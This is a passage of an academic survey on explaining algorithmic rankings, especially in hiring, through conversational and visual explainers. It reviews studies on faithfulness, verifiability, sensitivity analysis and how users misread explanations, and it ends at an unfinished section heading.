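Few systems start from a ranking. *TRIVEA* (2023) describes one that does, a visual tool without dialogue for exploring rankings produced by a trained model. The tool's intended users include students choosing a university from a published ranking and administrators who want to know why competitors rank above them. The developers refined its design in pilot studies with four data science practitioners.

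Fitzpatrick, Yuan and Dasgupta (2024), who include two of the researchers behind TRIVEA, present *TalkToRanker*, a conversational interface for people without technical expertise who use rankings to decide, for example, whom to hire or admit. It combines established explanation methods with a large language model and answers in text and charts. The charts are useful because a picture of all five scores shows how close Dev is, which a sentence comparing Ben with Chloe would leave out. The researchers demonstrate the system through scenarios with an admissions officer. TalkToRanker is the closest match to the recruiter's case, but its abstract mentions no test with users, and scenarios written by the developers can't establish whether an officer would understand the ranking or notice a fault in it.

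A design from online shopping separates the ranking from the conversation. *Cleo* (2026) describes a chatbot for choosing a laptop. The shopper describes what they need, and the system computes a loss for price, memory, storage and screen size. It adds these losses into an overall score, where a lower score means a better match. A button labelled "Why this ranking?" opens a table that shows the losses and whether each laptop meets the required brand and graphics processor. *Transparent by Design, Usable in Practice?* (2026) is a usability study of a laptop advisor with this kind of architecture, in which fixed rules determine the order and a language model writes descriptions based on the product catalogue. The shopper can open the explanation for up to three of nine recommended laptops.

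In this arrangement the language model cannot invent a reason for the order, because the losses come directly from the ranker. A firm with a scoring formula could explain its ranking of applicants the same way. But the shopper can compare the target with their own request, which a recruiter who did not choose the weights cannot do. Someone who asked for 16 GB of memory can see at once that the system has the wrong target if it penalises laptops for lacking 32.

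### Faithfulness

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reports what the ranker computed. "Ben leads because he has better references than Chloe" sounds plausible but is unfaithful, because both score 6 for references. A conversational explainer can be unfaithful if its calculation misrepresents the ranker or if its wording misrepresents the calculation.

TalkToModel checks the first of these automatically. It computes several attributions for a case, using SHAP and four settings of LIME. For each one, it makes small random changes to the features the attribution ranks highest and measures how much the model's prediction moves, since changes to important features should have large effects. It then presents the attribution with the largest total effect, unless the user has asked for a particular method.

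This check favors attributions that define importance as how much the score moves when a feature changes. For the firm's three-feature formula, it would examine only the top feature of each attribution. An attribution that lists the weights ranks the test first, and a one-point change in the test moves the score by 0.5. The attribution that compares Ben with the average applicant ranks experience first, and a one-point change in experience moves the score by only 0.3. The check would therefore rate the list of weights higher, although the comparison with the average is arithmetically exact and closer to what a recruiter wants to know about Ben. The check also measures changes in the prediction rather than in anyone's position in the ranking.

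Prepared templates protect the second link, from numbers to words. A template is a sentence with gaps for the numbers, so although it can be clumsy, it can't add a reason to the computed result. According to Wang and colleagues, conversational explainers have relied on a fixed set of operations instead of free chat mainly because their conversations need to be as faithful as possible, which freely generated text can't guarantee.

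### Language models that call tools

Developers can now also give a language model a set of functions, such as one that compares two applicants and one that recomputes the list with different weights. The model picks a function, fills in the names or weights, receives the result and writes the reply. The model's role resembles a parser's, but it can use several functions in a row and phrase the answer to suit the question. If the recruiter asks whether Chloe would get an interview if experience counted for less, the model can rerun the ranking with several weights and find the weight at which she passes Ben.

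This freedom creates a new risk that the model will answer without calling any function, and the reply would look the same as one based on a calculation. An interface can make the difference visible by linking each claim to the calculation behind it. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tested such links with crowd workers, who saw a chatbot's statements about data with citations, with the underlying code, or with neither. They rated the statements as much more accurate and reliable when they came with citations or code. Citations also made people feel they understood the system better, while code made no clear difference. These ratings measure people's confidence, but links would help oversight only if people open them and become less confident when the calculation doesn't support the claim.

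### Translator or author

Putting a computed attribution into words is a different task for a language model from working out the attribution itself. Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested the two tasks separately in *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk Models?* They trained a logistic regression (a kind of weighted sum) and an XGBoost model, which combines many decision trees, to predict defaults from 24 features of a loan. They calculated each feature's contribution from the weights for the logistic regression and with SHAP for XGBoost. They then gave 500 loans to GPT-4-turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

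As translators, the language models received a list of features in order of importance and had to return it in the same order. Their 3,000 outputs contained one error, in which a model changed delinquencies in the past two years to delinquencies in the past two months. But the prompt told the models to copy the list exactly and explain nothing, so the test doesn't show how accurate they are when they have to write sentences about the list.

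When the models wrote the explanation themselves, they received only the borrower's details and the predicted probability of default, and had to name the four features that contributed most. In a second version, they also saw two solved examples, the loans with the highest and lowest predicted risk. The table gives the average share of the four features they named correctly.

| Language model | Logistic regression, no examples | Logistic regression, two examples | XGBoost, no examples | XGBoost, two examples |
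|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 20% | 51% | 21% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6% | 41% | 23% | 32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7% | 18% | 10% | 20% |

Picking four of the 24 features at random would get 17% right on average. Without examples, the models did little better than this, and sometimes worse, and none named all four features correctly for any borrower. With examples, the best combination named all four correctly for 13 of 500 borrowers. When the researchers asked for all 24 features in order, Gemini often stopped after one or two, and the other two models' rankings had a Kendall's tau below 0.4 with the correct order.

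Newer language models might score higher, but the main obstacle was that the prompt contained nothing about how the credit model worked, apart from the two examples in the second version. Geng and colleagues think the language models probably relied on general ideas about what makes a loan risky. Explanations based on such ideas are most accurate when the ranker behaves conventionally. If the firm's software treated a missing reference as a zero, a language model that had seen only the applicants' files would probably give a conventional reason for the low position and so hide the fault.

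Part of the disagreement may also come from the choice of reference, since a different attribution method or comparison group would have put other features in the top four. This matters more for XGBoost than for logistic regression, where the contributions at least follow directly from the weights. Even so, the models' explanations are unsuitable for practical use, because a lender has to give reasons that someone can trace back to the model.

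Islam and Zhao (2025), in *How Reliable are LLMs for Reasoning on the Re-ranking task?*, had a language model write free text from attributions instead of just copying them. They trained language models to rank search results in environmental science and used SHAP to find the ten words that contributed most to a result's score. They then gave GPT-4o these words and their values, along with the query and the text of the result. The explanations GPT-4o wrote without the values mostly summarised the document, while those it wrote with the values referred to specific words. The researchers judged the explanations with values markedly more coherent and relevant, but they did not measure this or ask users.

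Their published examples also show how a translation can depart from the attribution values. For a query about trends in atmospheric CO2, GPT-4o's explanation describes the words "measurement" and "monitoring" as having a "high attribution". These words come sixth and eighth out of ten in the list it received, with values of 0.19 and 0.15, against 0.33 for "atmospheric". The explanation also says that a mention of the research network ICOS reinforces the source's credibility, but the attribution contains no information about credibility. A user who saw only the text couldn't spot either problem. Each explanation also covers only one document, so it can't show why that document ranks above the next one.

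Dialogue may still help people understand an explanation they are looking at. In one comparison from *Conversational Explanations* (2025), people tried to select the right model after seeing LIME explanations. Those who then discussed the explanations with the language model LLaVA-1.5 improved from 36% to 44%, while a control group fell from 36% to 32%. Differences between individuals were larger than either change, so this is weak evidence.

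### When the ranker is a language model

All of these designs assume a ranker that software can query separately from the conversation. If the firm has instead pasted five résumés into a chatbot and asked it to rank them, there are no stated weights to report. The firm can ask the chatbot for its reasons, but the answer is another output of the same model, and someone has to test whether it matches what determined the order.

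If the model attributes Chloe's third place to her lack of experience, the recruiter can test this by adding two years to her file and running the ranking again. If she stays third, the stated reason was at best incomplete. The recruiter should repeat the test with the files in different orders, since Roy and colleagues found that order alone can change which résumé a model picks.

The freelance study by Hoffmann and colleagues applied the same principle on a large scale. The attributes of its artificial profiles varied independently, so, for example, the average difference in score between profiles at €400 and €500 a day can only come from the rate. A regression calculates these differences for all attributes at once, each relative to a strong reference profile. Gemini scored all 172,800 pairs of profile and project three times, and the score varied between runs for only 2.5% of them. A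 more flexible model, which allows attributes to interact, explained 93% of the variation in scores, three percentage points more than the weighted sum, so treating the scores as a sum lost little.

These weights can be used to check the reasons Gemini gave. The prompt asked for a score followed by a justification of up to two sentences, so the model generated the score first and the justification can't have influenced it. Some justifications fit the measured weights. For example, Gemini described part-time work as negotiable, and a preference for it had almost no effect on the score. Others fit only partly. Rates below the client's budget did lower scores, as the justifications implied, but one justification added that a low rate may indicate limited experience. Every profile stated the freelancer's experience, and the researchers had varied it independently of the rate, so a low rate carried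 no information about experience. The regression confirms that low rates reduced scores but can't show whether they did so for the reason Gemini stated.

Recovered weights are also averages, so they can hide differences between groups. Gemini penalised freelancers with Arabic-sounding names slightly less for inexperience and slightly more for a missing track record. When Hoffmann and colleagues repeated the study with writers of search-optimised web content, female-sounding names significantly lowered scores, which they had not done for software developers. A firm would therefore have to estimate the weights separately for each kind of job.

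The shift in weights between scoring and ranking is harder to interpret, and its size is uncertain. The researchers compared shares of the total, so if skills take a larger share, the other factors' shares must shrink even if their absolute effects stay the same. The ranking prompt printed in the paper is also identical to the scoring prompt, so readers cannot see how the researchers asked the model to rank.

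Another approach is to compare a language model's order with the orders that known rules produce. Arat and Sefer (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Reranker Behavior Under Fixed Evidence Pools*, gave three language models and two conventional methods the same 345 sets of eight news articles, each with a one-sentence query. One conventional method, BM25, ranks articles by the words they share with the query. The other, MMR, also avoids articles that repeat each other. Using the same sets matters because in most systems, including the résumé system of *ConFit v3*, an earlier stage selects the candidates, and differences in that selection can look like differences in ranking.

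All three language models received the same instruction to rank articles by relevance alone. They agreed only moderately with BM25, with a Kendall's tau of 0.19 for Llama, 0.33 for Qwen and 0.41 for GPT-5-mini, which means they put roughly 60% to 70% of article pairs in the same order as BM25. Their top three articles covered a share of the query's words 5 to 9 percentage points lower than the conventional methods' top three. GPT-5-mini chose more repetitive articles than either conventional method, while Llama's selections became less repetitive than BM25's when it could choose five.

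These measures describe a ranker's general tendencies, not why it placed one article above another. They can still correct a mistaken explanation. For example, a user might assume that the model simply counts matching words, but none of the three models does. A firm could likewise compare a chatbot's ranking of applicants with a ranking by test score alone to check whether "it mostly goes by the test" is true.

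In a second experiment, Arat and Sefer compared a newer GPT model with a smaller model trained specifically for ranking, using search passages whose relevance people had already judged. Both did well, with 74% and 69% of their top three passages relevant, but their top threes typically shared only about one passage. A firm that replaces one accurate ranker with another may therefore interview different people, and it can't assume that explanations it tested on the old ranker hold for the new one.

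## What a user can and cannot check

Even if the explainer accurately explains how the ranker placed Ben ahead of Chloe, the recruiter can still doubt that Ben should get the interview. Someone may have misread a CV, the weights may be hard to defend, or the score may have little to do with how well people work. The recruiter can settle some of these doubts by asking the explainer more questions, but needs evidence from elsewhere to settle the others.

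### Asking again and looking elsewhere

The easiest way for a recruiter to check an explanation is to ask another question. If one answer is that Ben ranks above Chloe because of his experience, and a later answer is that Chloe has more experience, at least one is wrong. Similarly, contributions of −0.5 and +0.6 add up to 0.1, so they can't explain a lead of 0.3. But consistent answers are only weak evidence that the explanation is correct. If the explainer uses a file that someone edited after the ranking, its answers will agree with each other even where the file is wrong. To find the error, the recruiter needs something the explainer didn't produce, such as the CV, the firm's written formula or the original list.

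Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, tested both kinds of check on answers from language models. Raters saw a question, an answer and the model's justification, and judged whether the answer was correct. The researchers split the answers into four groups, by whether the answer was right or wrong and whether a rater could already judge it correctly without the justification. They then averaged the raters' accuracy over the groups with equal weight, so guessing gives 0.5. Plain accuracy would be misleading, because a rater who accepts every answer from a model that is right 90% of the time would score 90% without catching any errors.

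The researchers then had a model rewrite the justifications. In one version, the model compared the answer with other answers to the same question and pointed out where they disagreed. This helped raters on both sets of maths problems, by 0.02 to 0.08 for each of three models, but made them worse for two of the three on a set of factual questions that often draw confident wrong answers. In the other version, a stronger model checked each factual statement and marked the doubtful ones. This helped raters on both factual sets for all three models, by 0.03 to 0.09.

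Zhu and colleagues suggest that a faulty calculation tends to show up as an inconsistency, while each factual statement needs its own verification. Ben's 8 for experience is a factual statement, so ten consistent answers about it would not show that his CV supports it. The evidence is limited because the raters in the main tests were language models, and the outside source was another language model, not a document. In a small study, 19 students judged maths answers slightly less accurately with a justification (81%) than without one (84%).

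An earlier experiment with people supports the same conclusion. According to the summary in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), explanations made participants rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. Participants relied less on incorrect answers when sources were cited or when the explanations were visibly inconsistent.

### When an explanation helps a decision

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations of a model's advice help people decide only where they help them verify that advice. Fok and Weld study when a person and a model together do better than either would alone. The person receives the model's advice on a case, perhaps with an explanation, and makes the final decision.

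To do better than both the model alone and their own unaided judgment, a person has to accept the model's good advice and reject its bad advice, so they must be able to tell the two apart in each case. An explanation can help only by making this easier. Suppose a model claims that a maze has a way out. Without an explanation, the person must solve the maze or trust the model. If the explanation is a line drawn from the entrance to the exit, they can check the claim in seconds. Fok and Weld compare this to NP-complete problems in computer science, where finding a solution can take exponential time but checking one is quick.

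Their next premise is that most explanations, unlike the line in the maze, don't let a user check the answer. An attribution describes how a model reached its output, and a model can reach a wrong output for a plausible reason. In their example, a model calls a film review positive and highlights its praise for the special effects, but the reviewer ends by calling the film terrible. A model can also be right for a bad reason, so its explanation may lead someone to reject a correct answer. Finally, many decisions have no answer that anyone could verify at the time. For example, whether a borrower repays depends partly on what happens after the loan.

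Fok and Weld support the argument with 29 results from earlier studies. They judge that the explanation let people verify the model's advice in five of these, and in all five the person and the model together did better than either alone. This happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three, people who saw just the advice and the model's confidence, without an explanation, also did better than either alone.

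The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were known. Which ones do is also not always obvious. Two of the studies gave people written rationales for multiple-choice questions about long texts, yet only one was counted as allowing verification. The successes all come from mazes and question answering, so the type of task may explain part of the difference.

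Rankings are a hard case for this argument because often no single order is correct. Two sensible recruiters could weigh the test and experience differently without either making an error. Fok and Weld use a distinction from psychology between tasks whose answer can be shown to be correct, such as a sudoku, and tasks of judgment. They count evaluating loan applications as a task of judgment, and choosing between Ben and Chloe seems to be one too.

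Even with an agreed standard, checking a candidate's position means comparing him with the others. Fok and Weld imagine a maze with three exits in which the model names the one closest to the entrance. They expect that drawing the route to this exit would help very little, because the person would still have to find the other two routes, but that drawing all three would help a lot. They haven't tested this, but the example fits rankings well. Even a complete explanation of Ben's score covers only one candidate, and a recruiter who wants to verify that he is second needs all five scores.

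Fok and Weld treat verification as a matter of degree, so an explanation can be useful even if it helps with only part of the task. A line covering 90% of the route would still save work. Similarly, a recruiter who can't verify that Ben deserves an interview can verify some of the narrower claims behind that conclusion. Fok and Weld add that faithfulness matters less than verifiability for a single decision, because even an invented justification is useful if someone can check it. This is less convincing for rankings, because a recruiter can't recompute a score without the weights that the ranker actually used.

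### Recomputing the score

A user can most easily verify that the score follows from the formula. The recruiter asks which ratings and weights gave Chloe 7.0 and repeats the sum: 0.5 × 8 + 0.3 × 6 + 0.2 × 6 = 7.0. Verifying her third place takes four more sums. The weights should come from the firm's own document, because if the explainer supplies the weights, the ratings and the total, the check confirms only the explainer's arithmetic.

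For a trained model, the firm can keep the applicants' files and the version of the model it used, then run the model again. A matching score shows that the model produced the original score from that file. It doesn't explain why the model gave that score. A language model may give a different score on the second run, so the firm should also keep the original output.

Outsiders can't recompute a published ranking if the publisher keeps the formula secret. *TRIVEA* trains learning-to-rank models on several years of published positions and on public data about the ranked institutions, then explains the models. One example uses the Times Higher Education ranking from 2011 to 2016, with 818 universities and ten attributes, such as teaching, research and the percentage of international students. Another uses a ranking of the 50 American states by their finances, with 33 attributes.

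Some models reproduced the published order much better than others. For the university ranking, six models' precision in the top ten ranged from 0.07 to 0.98, where 1 is perfect. A model that is accurate on average can still be inaccurate in the part of the list the user cares about. The tool therefore shows how many places separate each university's rank in the model from its published rank. Users can hide universities whose error is too large.

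A poor fit is a reason not to rely on that model's explanations. A good fit shows that the public attributes are enough to reproduce the order, but the publisher may have used them differently or used something else. The developers acknowledge that their models don't recover the scoring function, because the models are trained on positions, not scores.

A formula can reproduce a ranking exactly and still have the wrong weights. Weights of 0.62 for the test, 0.38 for experience and zero for references rank the five applicants in the same order as the firm's formula. An outsider who found these weights would wrongly conclude that references don't count. With more applicants and more years of data, fewer alternative formulas would fit, but it would still be hard to separate the effects of attributes that rise and fall together.

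Explaining the fitted model adds another source of error. The tool offers LIME and a second method based on individual conditional expectation (ICE), which tracks how a model's output changes as one attribute changes. The two mostly agreed for the university ranking but often disagreed for the state finances. In a scenario about a student choosing a university, ICE put the student-to-staff ratio first, contradicting LIME. The developers leave the choice of method to the user, who cannot tell which is closer to the secret formula. Four researchers who tried the tool gave positive feedback, but the developers had not yet run a controlled study. A conversational explainer attached to the fitted model would be answering questions about that model rather than the secret formula, and should make this clear in its replies.

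### Checking the ratings

A correct calculation can still use wrong ratings. If Chloe's experience deserves a 7 instead of a 6, she scores 7.3, ties with Ana for first place and takes Ben's interview slot. Every explanation the recruiter saw before the correction could have been faithful to the calculation. If the firm keeps records, the explainer can show who entered the 6 and when, but the recruiter still needs Chloe's CV or a former employer to confirm the rating.

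The explainer can help a recruiter decide what to check first. In nine of the 15 ratings, a one-point error could change who gets the interviews, and in two more it could produce a tie for second place. An error of that size in the other four, Ana's references and Eva's three ratings, would do neither. A recruiter with little time should therefore start with Ben and Chloe, for whom every rating matters. This advice assumes that errors are small. If software missed a page of Eva's CV and her experience deserves a 10 instead of a 4, she ties with Ana for first place.

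When software fills in the ratings, the recruiter has to check what the software extracted from each document. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) studied a similar task with 162 members of the US public. Participants judged 15 answers that a language model had extracted from three popular articles about threatened animals. On average, 30% of the answers were deliberately wrong. One group could read the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer's wording, and the third saw a language model's explanation. The last column of the table is approximate because it is calculated from the published averages.

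| Help with checking | Seconds per correct judgment | Answers accepted | Overall accuracy | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 71.5% | 85.7% | 26% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 | 64.7% | 83.1% | 19% |
| Explanation | 25.4 | 86.5% | 80.8% | 60% |

The groups did not differ significantly in overall accuracy. People with explanations accepted nearly all the correct answers, which made up for accepting so many wrong ones. But the last column matters most for catching errors, and people with explanations did much worse there than people with the source text.

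The experiment's design put explanations at a disadvantage. The researchers told participants that a different AI would check each answer, but had prompted it to justify the answer, whether right or wrong. It sometimes objected anyway. Participants in this group also couldn't open the article. An explainer that looked for evidence on both sides might do better.

The results still support showing the recruiter the CV lines behind each rating instead of a paragraph justifying it. But when an answer combined several pieces of information, people who read the full article were significantly more accurate than people given explanations. An experience rating may depend on several jobs, and a few extracted lines could leave one out.

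### How firmly the order holds

Even with correct ratings, the order depends on the weights, and moving just over 0.033 from experience to the test is enough to put Chloe above Ben. If references stay at 0.2 and the firm divides the remaining 0.8 between the test and experience, three different pairs can get the interviews:

| Weight on the test | Interviews |
|---|---|
| Below about 0.433 | Ben and Dev |
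| About 0.433 to 0.533 | Ana and Ben |
| Above about 0.533 | Ana and Chloe |

Ana ranks first, but if the test and experience each had a weight of 0.4, she would score 7.0 and miss an interview, because Ben and Dev would both score 7.2. An explainer that can rerun the ranking can find the weights at which the outcome changes, but it can't determine which weights are right, because that depends on what the firm wants in a new hire.

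This kind of testing is called sensitivity analysis. *A Human-in-the-loop Workflow for Multi-Factorial Sensitivity Analysis of Algorithmic Rankers* (Yuan and Dasgupta, 2023) proposes a way to do it for rankers that use a weighted sum. Users specify how the features are distributed and correlated, and the software simulates candidates to match. Users can then see in a visual interface how the explanations change with the distributions, the ranker's settings and the part of the list being examined. The explanations approximate Shapley values using each feature's distance from its average, as in the earlier calculation that gave Ben +0.42 for experience.

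A firm could use such simulations to test a formula before anyone applies. The distributions affect how much each weight counts. If almost every applicant gets a 7 or 8 on the test, for example, experience may decide most of the order despite its lower weight. To check whether Ben's lead over Chloe is secure, however, the firm has to vary the weights and ratings on the real list instead of using simulated applicants. Pliatsika and colleagues found that small changes in features can cause large changes in position, so the recruiter shouldn't assume that a small error has a small effect.

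### Displaying uncertainty about position

A recruiter who doesn't know that the order of candidates could easily change may never ask about it. Nair, Vejsbjerg and colleagues (2025), in *Humble AI in the real-world*, built a prototype for a hiring platform that displays this uncertainty automatically. It replaces a candidate's single position with a rank set, which lists the positions the candidate could take and the probability of each.

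Suppose the experience ratings of Ben and Chloe could each be one point too low, correct or one point too high, with equal probability, and everything else is certain. This gives nine equally likely combinations:

| Position | Ben | Chloe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 of 9 | 2 of 9 |
| 2 | 2 of 9 | 2 of 9 |
| 3 | 2 of 9 | 2 of 9 |
| 4 | 2 of 9 | 3 of 9 |

Ben's expected position is 2.33 and Chloe's is 2.67. If ties count in the applicant's favour, he makes the top two in five of the nine combinations and she does in four. Ben is ahead, but a list that only gives their ranks, second and third, doesn't show how close they are.

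Because the prototype has no such probabilities, it hides random parts of each candidate's profile, has the screening model score the incomplete versions, and draws from these scores many times to simulate rankings. When the recruiter turns on "humble" mode, the main list orders candidates by expected position. A second list shows those with high entropy, a measure that is greatest when every position is equally likely. Nair and colleagues suggest that these candidates may need manual review.

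The researchers tried the method on real job descriptions and anonymised profiles, assuming pools of 1,000 candidates and recruiters who look at 50. Most candidates' ranges overlapped so much that the researchers call those candidates indistinguishable. The top 50 also changed considerably. For a software job using the React framework, the reported similarity means that the ordinary and new top 50s shared only 12 people. For a business development manager job, they shared none.

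Nair and colleagues think this supports their call for caution with AI in hiring, but it could also be a reason to doubt the new list. A profile with parts missing is a different profile, so a model may score it differently even if it was not uncertain about the complete one. The researchers also simulated noisy scores for candidates with a known true order, and ranking by average position recovered this order better than ranking by a single score. Averaging helps when errors vary from one draw to the next. But if a model underrates everyone with an unconventional career, every draw can contain the same error, and these applicants may get low positions with little apparent uncertainty.

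Thirty recruiters, HR professionals and policy makers discussed the prototype in a half-day workshop. One participant warned that recruiters might attribute the uncertainty to the candidate instead of the model. Participants also said that recruiters have little time for detailed reviews, which is a problem because the display recommends more of them. The researchers have not yet tested whether the display changes whom recruiters choose.

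### Applicants the ranker never received

The checks described so far cover only people on the list. Suppose 60 people applied for the job and a filter removed 55 before the ranking because they lacked a particular degree. The explainer could perfectly explain the order of the remaining five with no record of the other 55. The "humble" prototype has the same limit, since it can bring up an uncertain candidate from far down the list but not someone the ranker never received.

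The recruiter needs to know how many people applied and how many applications the ranker received. If the numbers differ, the recruiter also needs the rejected applications and the rules of the filter that removed them. An explainer with access to the filter could report which rule removed each person, but someone has to read the applications to judge whether the rule was sensible.

If six of the 55 applicants were suitable, a random sample of 20 would miss all six about 6% of the time. Finding no suitable applicant in the sample therefore makes a serious fault in the filter less likely but does not rule it out. The firm could read all 55 applications, but a large employer would have to rely on samples.

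### Comparing groups

Explanations of individual positions are also poor evidence about how a ranking treats groups. Suppose a firm shortlists 30 of 100 applicants from one group and 18 of 100 from another, so the second group's rate is 0.6 times the first's. Each rejected applicant might get an accurate explanation, such as too little experience or a low test score, but none of these explanations would show the difference between the groups' rates.

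To calculate it, the firm needs shortlisting records for many applicants and each applicant's group. The recruiter can then ask what share of each group was shortlisted. One vacancy provides far too little data. Even with 100 people in each group, a gap of this size would occur by chance about 5% of the time if both groups had the same underlying shortlisting rate.

The ratio also doesn't show what caused the gap. The groups may differ in relevant qualifications, the ratings may be less accurate for one of them, or the formula may give weight to something that has little to do with the job. An attribution can help. Pliatsika and colleagues describe DEXER, a system that detects group disparities in the top k and then uses SHAP to look for features that explain them. If experience accounts for most of the gap, the firm still has to find out whether the job requires that much experience.

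### Comparing scores with outcomes

The final claim is that the score predicts what it is supposed to predict. The firm presumably wants people who will do the job well, so applicants with higher scores should tend to become better employees. A user cannot check this from the formula or the applicants' files. Someone has to record how people perform and compare this with their scores.

Such data are rare in hiring. Nair and colleagues note that the true outcome of a screening decision is unknown and that there is little research on the long-term results of hiring tools. Even Jobindex has no hiring outcomes for the people its recruiters contact. Part of the problem is selection, because if the firm hires Ana, it will learn how well she works but not how Chloe would have done. Comparing only people who scored above 7 also reveals little about whether a 5.5 should rule someone out.

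A firm could learn more by occasionally hiring someone from below the cutoff, preferably chosen at random from those it considers qualified, and having managers assess everyone's work without seeing the scores. A single outcome is weak evidence of a prediction's quality, so the firm would need many hires, and a firm that fills one job a year may never make enough. Fok and Weld give the example of two identical loan applications that receive the same advice. If one borrower repays and the other defaults, the advice looks right in one case and wrong in the other, although nobody could have told the two apart beforehand.

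The explainer can retrieve and summarise outcome data if the firm has them. Without them, any answer about whether a high score predicts good work is a guess. The table lists the six claims, each with a question and the evidence needed to answer it.

| Claim | Question to ask | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The score follows from the formula | Which ratings and weights gave Chloe 7.0? | The firm's written formula and a recalculation, or a rerun of the stored model |
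| 2. The inputs are right | Where did Chloe's 6 for experience come from? | Her CV, test paper or former employer |
| 3. The order is stable | How far can the weights or ratings move before someone else gets an interview? | Reruns of the real list with other plausible weights and ratings |
| 4. No filter removed a suitable person | How many people applied, and how many did the ranker receive? | The filter's rules and the rejected applications |
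| 5. The ranking treats groups alike | What share of each group reached the shortlist? | Shortlisting records for many applicants, with their groups |
| 6. The score predicts good work | How did people with high and low scores perform once hired? | Performance records, including some people from below the cutoff |

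## Conclusions an explanation does not support

An accurate explanation can still mislead a recruiter who concludes too much from it. Chloe could have got an interview with a slightly better test result, but that doesn't mean the test held her back, since it was also her strongest feature. The set of conclusions that an explanation supports is its explanatory scope, and users often can't tell which conclusions fall outside it.

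In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi call an explanation leaky if reading it correctly depends on details that it hides. They borrow the term from software, where a leaky abstraction is a simplification that works until a hidden detail matters. Whether an explanation leaks depends on what the reader wants to know. The counterfactual about Chloe's test is enough for someone who asks what would have got her an interview. Someone who asks what counted against her would also need to know that the explainer looked for the smallest change that reverses the outcome, a search that favours features with large weights.

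Explanations that are easy to read can be especially misleading. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023) showed 200 people four kinds of explanation of models that predict disease. For each kind, participants judged one statement about information the explanation gave and one about information it left open. 68% understood what a chart of each feature's overall importance showed, and 53% understood what a counterfactual showed. Participants judged the statement about missing information most accurately with the counterfactual, but only 39% got it right. People who misread the importance chart were more confident than those who saw its limits. Participants who understood more of what the explanations showed were not significantly better at noticing what was missing.

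### Four questions about one applicant

Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi studied how such misreadings arise by interviewing nine people who had no training in machine learning and had applied for a credit card. A neural network had given an applicant called Alex a score of 31 for a higher credit limit. Participants saw an attribution of this score, a counterfactual, and a set of individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves, which show how the score changes when one feature varies and the others stay fixed.

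For example, Ben's ICE curve for the test is a straight line that rises from a score of 3.6 at a test result of 0 to a score of 8.6 at a test result of 10. *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (2013) introduced these curves because a chart of the average effect can hide differences between individuals.

Participants studied one explanation at a time and answered four questions using only what it showed. None of the three explanations contained enough information to answer all four questions. The numbers in brackets show how many of the nine participants inferred an answer that the explanation didn't support.

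| Question about Alex | Attribution | Counterfactual | ICE curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which three features had the biggest impact on his score? | Yes | No (7) | No (9) |
| Did his current value of a feature raise or lower his score? | Yes | No (4) | No (6) |
| Would a higher value of that feature raise or lower his score? | No (4) | No (1) | Yes |
| What could he change to reach a score of 50? | No (3) | Yes | Yes |

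Participants generally read an explanation correctly when it contained the answer, but when it didn't, they rarely said so and instead assumed something about how the explanation worked. Seven of them assumed the features in the counterfactual were the most important ones, the same mistake as blaming Chloe's test. All nine judged importance from the shape of the ICE curves, for instance by picking the steepest. Ben's steepest curve is for the test, because the test has the largest weight, but in the attribution of his score the test contributes nothing and experience contributes most.

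Four people used the attribution to predict what changing a feature would do. One of them concluded that three features needed to go up because their contributions were negative. But a contribution can also be negative because the value is too high, for example when someone has already used a large share of their credit.

The table's results for ICE curves are generous because the researchers accepted it when participants added up the effects from several curves to work out how Alex could reach 50. In a neural network, changing two features together can have a different effect from the sum of the two separate changes. The later experiment avoided this problem by asking about a change to only one feature.

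### Why extra explanations did not correct the errors

The participants next saw all three explanations together on a dashboard, which contained the answer to every question. They still didn't reliably correct themselves. They often chose the explanation they found most intuitive and used it for several questions. One participant, who had judged importance from the ICE curves and then compared them with the attribution, took the apparent agreement between the two as proof that the curves show importance. Another couldn't make sense of the attribution and ignored it.

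They then used an ordinary conversational explainer, in which a language model chose a suitable explanation for each question and software computed it. This made the right information easier to get, but some misreadings remained. One participant read an attribution and still believed that the features in the counterfactual were the important ones. The explainer had answered the question without addressing the mistaken belief behind it. Similarly, a recruiter who wrongly thinks Chloe's test held her back might ask what else counted against her. If the explainer correctly names experience and references, the recruiter may conclude that all three counted against her.

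This evidence is limited to nine people, all of whom used the chat last, and the researchers don't report how many misreadings remained afterwards. A larger study found that conversation can help. In *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?*, Zhang, Yang and Li (2023) showed 120 people visual explanations of which parts of a picture had influenced an image classifier. Half then discussed the explanations with a human expert they believed was an AI system, while the others read about the explanations for 15 minutes. Before and after, everyone tried to pick the most accurate of three classifiers that gave identical answers, so only the explanations could guide them. Conversation improved people's choices and their self-reported understanding, but reading did not.

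The two results are compatible because a human expert can notice a misunderstanding and correct it, while the ordinary explainer in the interviews had no step for doing so. Zhang and colleagues didn't test whether participants recognised which questions the explanations couldn't answer.

### How the Explanation Navigator replies

The Navigator first identifies what the user wants to know and checks whether the explanation on the screen can answer the question. If it can, the Navigator answers directly. Otherwise, it gives the reason the explanation can't support the conclusion, computes a new explanation that can, and shows it alongside the original.

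The design follows research on how people give up misconceptions. Correct information alone often leaves the old belief in place. It works better to identify the mistaken belief, explain why it is wrong and offer an alternative.

The Navigator judges the scope using a prepared entry for each kind of explanation. The entry describes the explanation's purpose, how the software generates it and which conclusions it can't support, including mistaken conclusions from the interviews. A language model, GPT-5.1, compares the user's question with the entry, and ordinary functions calculate the results. The reply includes only the limit that matters for the question, because users given a full list would have to work out which limits apply.

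The language model can still misjudge the question. In a sample of 100 questions from the later experiment, it chose a suitable function for 83. A wrong choice can be particularly misleading because the user has just learned not to rely on the original explanation and may trust the replacement more.

### The experiment with 316 people

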